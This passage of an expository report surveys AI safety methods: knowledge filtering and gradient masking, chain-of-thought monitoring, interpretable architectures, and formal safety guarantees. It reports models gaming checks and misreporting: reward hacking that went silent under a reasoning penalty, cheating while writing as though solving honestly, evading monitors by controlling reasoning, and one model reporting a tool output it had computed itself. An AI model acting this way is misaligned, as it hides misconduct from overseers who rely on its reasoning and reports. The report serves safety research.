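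Surviving ordinary post-training is also easier than surviving an attack. An attacker probably needs only examples of malice to make a helpful model malicious, because the model already has the relevant skills, whereas restoring biology knowledge that was filtered out of the training data requires finding the missing facts and teaching them to the model. A developer's own post-training may also cause problems, as it did with Mythos Preview. The published experiments on alignment pretraining do not show that its benefits would survive a frontier developer's full programme of reinforcement learning.

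Adding documents can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by including false information about dangerous biology. They had a language model rewrite the technical papers with either subtle or absurd errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts under attack, but it often raised their scores on the dangerous-knowledge questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that the models never formed a coherent false belief because the errors were made up separately for each paper. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will learn the intended lesson from synthetic documents.

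### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels, and a filter that misses a document lets the model learn everything in it. Gradient routing is an attempt to reduce the damage from such mistakes. The training algorithm adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which indicates how a small change in the weight would affect the error. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a mask that depends on the data. In the simplest case, the update for one weight w is

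w ← w − η m g

Here g is the gradient, η is the size of the adjustment, and m is 1 if the current text is allowed to change this weight and 0 otherwise. A developer can set m according to the text's label to control where in the network the model learns a subject, and can then delete that part.

Shilov and colleagues improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a few units in every layer for the dangerous subject and treat each piece of text according to its label:

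| Label | What the procedure does | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Sets the gradients of the general weights to zero | Reserved only |
| Clearly safe | Switches off the reserved weights while the model predicts | General only |
| Uncertain | Trains as usual | Both |

The second row matters because the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero when training ends, so the model must be trained to work without them.

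This method's advantage over filtering comes from unlabelled text. Once the reserved units have begun to specialise, a dangerous document that nobody labelled tends to activate them, and most of what the model learns from it is stored there too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter would have missed this text, and the model would have learned from all of it. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which means that less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

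For a more realistic test, they trained a model of 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared masking with two filters, a weaker one that deleted the biology articles and a stricter one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For any given level of general knowledge, masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It also kept some of the knowledge of neighbouring subjects that the stricter filter removed.

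An attacker with the weights needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the masked model to the level of an unfiltered one. Undoing the strict filter took the same amount, while undoing the weaker filter took 85 million tokens and undoing the established unlearning method took 13 million. Masking therefore resists fine-tuning about as well as filtering does, and its main advantage is that it tolerates bad labels.

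Masking costs more, however, because the masked model needed about 5% or 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. On a $100 million training run, this would add $5 million to $6 million, which is affordable but much more than the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* would cost. Shilov and colleagues also expect masking to fail, as filtering does, when a user supplies the missing information.

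They describe the work as a proof of concept, and it is further from frontier scale than the filtering experiments. The largest K2 model has roughly 1,500 times as many weights as their Wikipedia model. They measured only how well the models predicted text, because testing models this small for dangerous skills wouldn't be meaningful. Biology made up nearly 4% of their data, probably a much larger share than dangerous text would in practice.

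Leakage fell steadily as Shilov and colleagues went from 8 million weights to 64 million, which is a reason to expect improvement at larger scale. They contrast this with research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If filtering follows that pattern, filters will have to become more accurate as models grow to remain as effective. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about filters because they found that even a poor classifier could work well if the developer set it to remove more text and had enough computing power to make up for the loss. The two papers used different subjects and neither went beyond 1.8 billion weights, so it is unclear which approach would keep more unwanted knowledge out of a frontier model for the same money.

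*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adapts the idea for commercial use. Each layer of the model gets a small module for each restricted subject, alongside a core that learns everything else. The label on each training text determines which modules that text can change. When the model runs, the developer switches on the core and whichever modules the customer may use. A biosecurity laboratory could get the virology module while the public got only the core. If modules replaced the filters that now separate Fable from Mythos, the public version would run without the restricted knowledge, so tricking it would reveal less.

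If training text on a restricted subject is allowed to change the core as well as the module, the model gets better at that subject, but more of the knowledge remains in the core when the module is off. The developer also has to store the modules, so a thief who copied all the weights would get every restricted subject along with the core, whereas a filtered model has no such modules to steal.

Like filtering, routing needs a subject that someone can label, such as virology. It would be harder to confine all of a model's ability to deceive to one module, because deception relies on the same understanding of people that the model needs for teaching or negotiation.

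### Rewards that leave written reasoning informative

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and reading this "chain of thought" has become one of the main ways to catch misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors reading a model's reasoning did better than those seeing only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It also found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), signed by more than 20 researchers from rival companies and outside institutes, calls such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity".

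The fragility comes from training. Suppose a developer notices a model planning to cheat and decides to punish it for such plans. The reward for an attempt might be

R = T − λC

where T is 1 if an automatic checker accepts the solution, C is 1 if the grader sees cheating in the written reasoning, and λ is the size of the penalty. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, an honest failure earns 0, open cheating earns 1 − λ, and silent cheating earns 1. However large the developer makes λ, silent cheating pays best. Without the penalty, open and silent cheating earn the same, so training doesn't encourage the model to hide anything. It still rewards cheating, but the developer can see this and repair the exercise.

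Google has published evidence that this happens in practice. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or satisfying the checker without doing the task properly, had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google had already carried out this small run for another purpose, and it did not contribute to any released model.

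Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

These percentages have different bases, so it helps to put them on one scale. If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run the figures would be:

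| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts became about four times as common, while those the model mentioned at all fell by only a tenth. A monitor that read the reasoning could still have found nearly two-thirds of the cases at the end. The more serious problem was that shortcuts appeared to the developer to be decreasing when they were increasing.

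The penalty probably caused the decline in mentions of shortcuts, rather than some unrelated change over time. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and there the mentions stayed roughly constant. But the evidence is one small run and one comparison, and the 26% is based on signs of shortcuts rather than confirmed cases. Google cited the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. For similar reasons, Anthropic declines to train against the internal features it uses for monitoring.

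Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it honest, because other training choices can put pressure on it indirectly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Some runs included a common "KL penalty", which discourages a model from drifting too far from the text it would have written before the training. In those runs, the models learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the problem. The original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty probably discouraged the trained models from doing so, although nobody had intended to punish honest reasoning.

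Leaving the model's reasoning alone during training takes no extra computing power and removes no knowledge from the model. But the developer gives up a tempting training signal and may have to hide raw reasoning that it would rather not show customers. Even after protecting the reasoning for months, a developer can spoil it in a later stage of training, and anyone with the weights can spoil it deliberately.

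Unlike filtering and routing, this approach has some evidence from frontier models, although Google's run was small. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models were bad at following instructions about how to word their reasoning. This is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to keep a plan out of that reasoning. Larger models had more control, and further post-training reduced it.

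There was at least one exception. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

By November, OpenAI's view was more pessimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. This seems to conflict with the earlier result on post-training, but the effect probably depends on the details of the training. They also found that models that predict text better after pretraining can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Both measures are imperfect guides to how well a monitor would work, but Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they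 become more intelligent.

That expectation limits what carefully chosen rewards can achieve. They can avoid teaching a model to conceal its reasoning, but they can't make it write down steps it doesn't need to write. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth to do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Whether a monitor can follow that reasoning depends on the model's architecture.

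## Architectures designed to be understood

When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor has less to read. Developers can still examine the model's activations after training, but the tools for this miss an unknown amount. Some researchers therefore change the network itself, so that training produces parts people can name or connections they can trace.

The company Guide Labs has published the most detailed case for designing models to be understood. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that explanations made after training are unreliable because the model was not trained to be explainable. A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points can find different features. Other methods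 blank out part of the input and measure how the output changes, but the training data may not have included blanked-out inputs, so the change may reveal little about the model's normal behaviour.

Madsen and colleagues want training to produce explanations that meet five conditions. An explanation must refer to quantities the model uses in its computation. It must predict, within a stated margin, how changing one of those quantities would affect the output. The change must be of a kind that occurred in training. The names shown to people must describe the quantities accurately. Finally, the named quantities must account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation must report the rest.

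They are right that ordinary training guarantees none of this, but researchers can sometimes establish it afterwards. After training Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found directions in the model and changed its behaviour by suppressing them, which is fair evidence that the model was using them. Anthropic had to show this separately for each direction, whereas Guide Labs hopes to establish it for thousands of concepts at once.

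### A library of 33,000 concepts

To train a model on named concepts, the company first needed a list of concepts and a very large amount of text labelled with them. It used an existing language model, Mistral Small 3.1, to tag 44 million short passages with words and phrases describing their subject, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. Mistral Small then named the remaining clusters, and near-duplicates were merged.

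The finished library has 33,732 labels. Nearly all name subjects, ranging from broad ones like sports to narrow ones like ranked-choice ballot counting. About 80 describe tone, and eight concern alignment. A smaller model then applied the labels to 1.5 trillion tokens of training text, one passage at a time.

Mistral also evaluated much of the result, so any quirk in how it identifies concepts could have passed through every stage unnoticed. Guide Labs partly addressed this by testing the labels on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names, and tried to name them. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and called the list incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then scored several names from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators.

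So the names describe the word lists well, although some of the lists are noisy. It is less certain that the labels were applied to the right passages. On the same kind of scale, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present, Mistral rated the labels' relevance at 2.94 on average for passages that the labelling model had not seen in training.

### How an output score breaks down

Guide Labs used the labelled text to train Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Steerling learns by filling in hidden tokens, in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next one. The company chose this design partly because the model is then trained on inputs with hidden tokens. Someone can hide a word in the prompt to test how much it mattered, without giving the model an unusual input.

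The more important change comes at the end of the network. In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of activations h, and each possible output token y has its own list of weights, W_y. The token's score is the dot product h · W_y. Steerling has a "concept module" between the last layer and this calculation, which splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is the sum of the labelled concepts. Each concept has a fixed direction, learned in training, and the module multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present. The second part, u, works the same way for 101,196 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever the first two parts fail to capture. Because the score is a dot product, it splits up in the same way:

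score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

A hypothetical sentence begins "The clinic's computers were down because of a", and two possible next words are "virus" and "storm". To keep the sum short, this example assumes two active labelled concepts and no unlabelled ones.

| Part of h | Strength | Contribution to "virus" | Contribution to "storm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 0.8 | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 | 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 |
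| Infectious disease | 0.2 | 0.2 × 4.0 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |
| Remainder | – | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Score | | 4.0 | 1.0 |

If these were the only two candidates, the model would choose "virus" with a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or 95%. Computer security accounts for 2.8 points of the 3-point difference between the words' scores. Without it, the scores would be 1.6 and 1.4, and the probability of "virus" would fall to 55%. A reader can calculate this from the table without running the model again.

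The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever is missing, so the parts would add up to the right score even if the concepts were random directions with random names. A sparse autoencoder's features also add up exactly if the reconstruction error is included. The value of the breakdown depends on how much of the score the named concepts supply and whether their names are right.

### Training the model to use its concepts

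Guide Labs tries to secure both through the training objective, which adds three terms to the usual prediction error:

L = L_prediction + L_concept + L_reconstruction + L_independence

The concept term rewards the model for detecting the right labels. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't show which token expresses the concept, so the module calculates the probability that at least one token does. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Training pushes the passage's probability towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

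The reconstruction term trains the unlabelled concepts to represent whatever the correct labelled ones leave out, which shrinks the remainder. The independence term penalises correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts so that they don't encode the same information.

Two further measures discourage the model from bypassing the labels. During much of the training, the software often replaces the model's estimates of the labelled concepts with the correct values, which makes it harder for the model to use a concept's strength to carry unrelated information. The software also deletes the remainder at random times, so the model can't depend on it too heavily.

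By the company's measure, the concepts supplied 87.6% of the output scores before Steerling learned to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards. But these percentages include both labelled and unlabelled concepts. In the example above, the concepts supply 3.2 of the 4 points for "virus", or 80%, and that share would be the same if all 3.2 points came from unlabelled concepts.

### What the concept module costs

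Developers have long suspected that a model has to give up some capability to be understandable. To measure this, the company trained four families of models: next-token predictors and models that fill in hidden tokens, each with and without the concept module. For each family, it found the lowest prediction error L that a given amount of computing C could achieve and fitted a curve:

L(C) = aC^α

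The exponent α is negative because error falls as computing increases, and a more negative value means error falls faster. Adding the concept module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for the next-token predictors and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the others, so on these fits any handicap shrinks as models grow. Madsen and colleagues describe the effect as a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty.

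They also warn that the steeper slopes are partly an artefact. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model and only 4% of Steerling. This large share makes the smallest models perform badly, so the improvement at larger sizes looks faster than it otherwise would.

According to the paper, the tests covered three orders of magnitude of computing, but the budgets it lists range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used roughly 250 times the largest budget. Its prediction error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the company's best extrapolation method predicted. This is reasonable evidence that the penalty doesn't grow quickly. The evidence would be stronger if the company had also trained an 8-billion-weight model on the same data without the concept module.

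For the full-size model, Guide Labs relied on comparisons with other organisations' models, which had used between 2 and 16 times as much computing.

| Model | Average on 7 tests, before instruction training | Average on 6 tests, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
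| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scored about 10% below the other models' average, as the company says, and 23% below the best of them. After instruction training, the gap to the average widened to about 26%. Some of the shortfall must come from Steerling's smaller computing budget and the shortage of mathematics and code in its data, and the comparison can't separate these effects from the loss caused by the concepts.

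The company tested Steerling itself and took the other models' scores from published sources, so the testing conditions may have differed. It also has a commercial interest in the result, since its product Clarity serves Steerling to users. But it published several unfavorable results too, including the clearest evidence of a trade-off. In a smaller model, researchers removed the remainder so that every score had to come from concepts. The model's predictions were worse from the start of training, and its score on a test of common sense fell from about 36% to 31%. The remainder evidently supplied something useful that the concepts could not, and the company kept it.

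### Networks with most of their connections removed

The concept module explains only the last step. In Anthropic's maths example, Opus 4.6 reported 491 as a tool's output because it had worked out that number earlier. Steerling's breakdown might list "arithmetic" as a contributor to such an answer, but it wouldn't show where the number came from. Madsen and colleagues say they aren't claiming to make the whole network understandable.

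OpenAI has tried to make the earlier steps readable too. In an ordinary "dense" network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, forming what OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes as a web that no human can easily decipher. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with nearly all the connections missing. Training starts with a dense network. After each step, the software keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains.

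With so few connections, a neuron can't take part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, or "circuit", that could do the task alone. They froze every other part at its average value, so it carried no information about the current input. At the same task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

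The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. The model performed the task almost perfectly with only these parts, and it performed badly when the researchers removed them from the full network.

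Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested so that the model can close the right number of brackets. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A safety inspector would want results like this, because the researchers predicted a failure from the model's internals before seeing it in a test.

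*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes the idea further by trying to explain each weight on its own. It finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense one of the same ability, both to train and to run. A training run that costs $100 million with a dense network would therefore cost $10 billion to $100 billion with a sparse one. Better software could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues think sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones and are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

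Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead of replacing them. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect. They propose training a bridged model only on an important subject, such as deception or refusal, to support a safety case for a much larger model. This would cost far less than replacing the large model, but its developer would again have to show that an explanation made after training was accurate.

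Guide Labs and OpenAI reported such different trade-offs largely because their methods explain different amounts of the model. Guide Labs' concept module leaves the main network almost unchanged and labels part of its final state. OpenAI's method changes every layer, so it can reveal the steps of a calculation. Guide Labs' experiment with the remainder also suggests that explaining more involves a larger sacrifice, since the model got worse when the company required everything to be explained. Two projects can't establish a general rule, but these give little reason to hope that a frontier model could be fully explained without a large sacrifice.

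### How the explanations could mislead

Something dangerous could easily go unnoticed in the unlabelled parts. Steerling has three times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones, plus the remainder. The company can name some of the unlabelled concepts after training, but doing so relies on the kind of after-the-fact interpretation it set out to avoid.

Labelled concepts can mislead too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The breakdown would correctly show how much the concept added to a score, but the name wouldn't reveal that gender was part of the reason. The training measures reduce this problem but can't rule it out, and the independence term penalises only linear correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue for making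 interpretability a design requirement, but they also warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing story about a model doesn't hold up under scrutiny. An auditor who accepted such a story would gain unjustified confidence in the model.

A bigger problem for safety is that Steerling's labels mostly describe a passage's topic. If a model padded an invoice to cheat a customer, the label "invoicing" would be accurate but reveal nothing about the fraud. A developer could add labels for a model's own intentions, but that would require examples in which those intentions were known. The same lack of a right answer to check against limits interpretability after training.

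Guide Labs also found that its concepts gave less control than the design seemed to offer. If the model relies on a concept's direction, adding more of that direction inside the network should produce text about the concept. The company tried this with 72 concepts near the end of pretraining, and had Mistral score the text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for quality. Adding the direction scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better result overall. About a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how much of their direction the researchers added.

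The company concluded that Steerling's training had not included such interventions, so they violated the company's own third condition. The scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06 after extra training on these interventions. This supports the view that a model must be trained for the ways people will use its explanations, and shows that a developer can easily overlook one of those uses.

### From small models to frontier agents

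Neither project has tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Steerling's training ends with examples of good answers, and OpenAI's sparse models only predict Python code. The K2 Team's largest model, which was trained by reinforcement learning, has nearly 50 times as many weights as Steerling. Mythos Preview developed some of its bad behaviour during post-training, so readable internals would be most useful there.

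Post-training might also make the internals harder to read. Instruction training alone raised Steerling's independence loss from 1.5 to 2.9, meaning the labelled and unlabelled parts overlapped more, although the concepts' names fitted slightly better. Reinforcement learning would change the model to raise its scores, and nobody has shown that the concepts would keep their meanings. Madsen and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for the concepts it uses as well as for its answers. This could go wrong in the way Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning did. A model penalised for activating a "deception" concept might learn to carry the same information in the unlabelled part.

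With a new design, a developer also can't rely on some of what companies have learned over years about which training settings work. For Steerling, Guide Labs chose a schedule that hid more and more of the text as training went on, because it had done slightly better in a small experiment. In the full run, which used 320 chips for about three weeks, the schedule hid so much text that the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by about a quarter from its peak. The company noticed the decline but expected it to reverse, and found the cause only after the run. Further training on 150 billion tokens with a different schedule repaired most of the damage, but a frontier developer that made the same mistake could lose months.

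Adding only the concept module would be a smaller change. The module also works on an ordinary next-token predictor, so a developer could try it without adopting the rest of Steerling's design. Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would add less than 1% to a frontier model's weights. The model would lack the trained "blank" that lets people test which words in a prompt mattered, and the developer would still have to label trillions of tokens and accept an unknown loss of capability. Sengupta and colleagues also expect competing developers to resist transparency because it may expose their intellectual property, and they see outside audits and regulation as ways to change the incentives.

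## Systems with formal or structural safety guarantees

Even if researchers could read every part of a network, they would still have to judge whether it was safe. A proof would give stronger assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of bridge engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The paper calls for developers of powerful AI to meet a similar standard, with a stated limit on how likely a system is to cause harm.

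### World model, specification and verifier

In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a "guaranteed safe" system needs three components besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model and produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

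In the formal definition, the AI is a policy π, a rule that chooses actions based on past observations and actions. The world model m takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a limit is never broken. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m).

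The world model returns a set of distributions because some things are too uncertain to describe with a single one. For example, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to everything a person might do. The model can instead list a range of behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. On the paper's 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, ordinary testing is near the bottom and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. The verifier can check the AI's outputs before they take effect and block any it can't verify, so the scheme doesn't require anyone to understand the AI itself.

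### Example: keeping a room within limits

Suppose an AI controls the temperature of a hypothetical medicine store, which must stay between 15 and 25°C. Once a minute, the AI chooses a change u of up to 2 degrees in either direction. The world model is

x′ = x + u + d, where −0.5 ≤ d ≤ 0.5

Here x is the temperature now and x′ is the temperature a minute later. Everything else that affects the room, such as the weather or an open door, goes into d. The only assumption about d is that it never exceeds half a degree either way, and the model doesn't predict its value.

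The specification is that x′ must always be between 15 and 25. The verifier therefore approves a proposed change only if

15.5 ≤ x + u ≤ 24.5

because the next temperature is then within the limits whatever d turns out to be. If the room is at 24 degrees and the AI proposes warming it by 1 degree, the verifier rejects the proposal, since the room could reach 25.5. A simple backup controller then cools the room by half a degree instead. The backup always has an acceptable move, because even at 25 degrees, cooling by half a degree gives 24.5. So if the room starts within the limits, it stays within them for as long as the model is right.

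This proof takes a few lines and doesn't depend on how the AI chooses u. The main attraction of the approach is that the room would be safe even if the AI were a huge network that nobody understands, or one with a hidden aim of spoiling the medicine.

### The chance that the model is wrong

The guarantee applies to the model, so the real risk has two parts. Let δ be the proved bound on the probability of harm if the model is right, and ε the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Any harm happens either with the model right or with it wrong, so

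P(harm) ≤ δ + ε

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate the second part. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, it is right for all n steps with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ, so ε is at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

In the medicine store example, suppose the model also allows for equipment failure, with a probability of at most 1 in 10 million per minute. The proof then gives a small δ instead of zero. Suppose also that in one minute out of 100,000, something happens that the model rules out, such as somebody propping the door open on a freezing night.

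| Period | Proved bound, δ | Model error, ε | Bound on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.014% | 1.43% | 1.44% |
| One week | 0.10% | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| One year | 5.1% | 99.5% | None (over 100%) |

These are upper bounds, and the real risk is probably lower because most unexpected events would happen while the room was safely near 20 degrees. Model error makes up about 99% of the one-day bound, so improving the proof would hardly lower it.

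Supporters of the approach suggest guaranteeing safety for only a short period, then verifying the system again. They also recommend a monitor that compares each reading with the model's prediction and switches to the backup if the two don't match. Both measures suit a medicine store, where trouble builds up over minutes. They would help much less if the harm itself were the first sign that the model was wrong, as when an AI has already sent a dangerous file.

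The value of q has to come from observation. If a million minutes of records, or nearly two years, show no change larger than the model allows, the formula for clean tests gives an upper bound on q of about 3 in a million per minute. The guarantee therefore still depends on testing, but testing a room has an advantage over testing a frontier model, which may recognise a test and behave better. However, the records date from before the AI took over. If it runs the equipment in ways nobody had tried, the model of the room could be wrong more often than the records suggest.

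### The claim that only proof is enough

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) so that it provably meets requirements set by people is the only path that guarantees safe control. In their view, an AI's computations are dangerous only if they lead to harmful actions, and people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions are acceptable. People could then require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends.

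Their plan also covers hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. They would start with simple sensors and processors that have proofs based on physics, then combine them into larger systems. Possible products include AI chips that work only in a permitted place or stop working after a set time.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm and rewrote it as a Python program, which his team then proved adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition and the learned algorithm was short enough to extract, but neither is true of a frontier model's general behaviour.

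If a guarantee means a proof, it is almost true by definition that only proofs can guarantee safety, but that doesn't show that anyone can produce them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible and noted that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are reliable within known conditions, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. This is convincing about physics, but they concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

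Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is more modest. It accepts estimated bounds as well as proofs, and presents the approach as one of several worth funding.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been running a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs.

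The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, explained that ARIA had dropped a plan to fund a team developing specialised AI for this work because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann, the current director, reports that the £18 million set aside for that team went to software tools instead, and writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

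The tools include a common language for modelling systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. ARIA also wants a database where many AI agents can work on proofs in parallel. It would accept a claim only with a valid proof. Other tools should help people examine the specifications. Ammann expects this examination to matter more as AI takes over the proving, because people will then mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions.

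Part of the work concerns neural networks that control machines. Proving directly that a network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, because the grid has too many possible states and they interact in complicated ways. The programme's alternative is to train a "neural certificate", which in the simplest case is a function V that measures how far the system is from its resting state. If V falls at every step, the system must settle down, so nobody has to trace all the paths it could take. Finding a suitable V is hard, but AI can search for one, and checking a proposed V is much easier.

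In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. He cited a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, which had shown a decade earlier that formal verification could make software meaningfully secure. A firewall is much more achievable than a gatekeeper for general-purpose AI, but it is ordinary software that AI helps to write and would not guarantee what an AI does, which was the aim of Dalrymple's original programme.

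### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to avoid dangerous actions by building a system that has no goals. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and that year he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal argument for its safety.

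They think current training encourages unintended goals in two ways. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for how its answers affect the people or programs that grade them.

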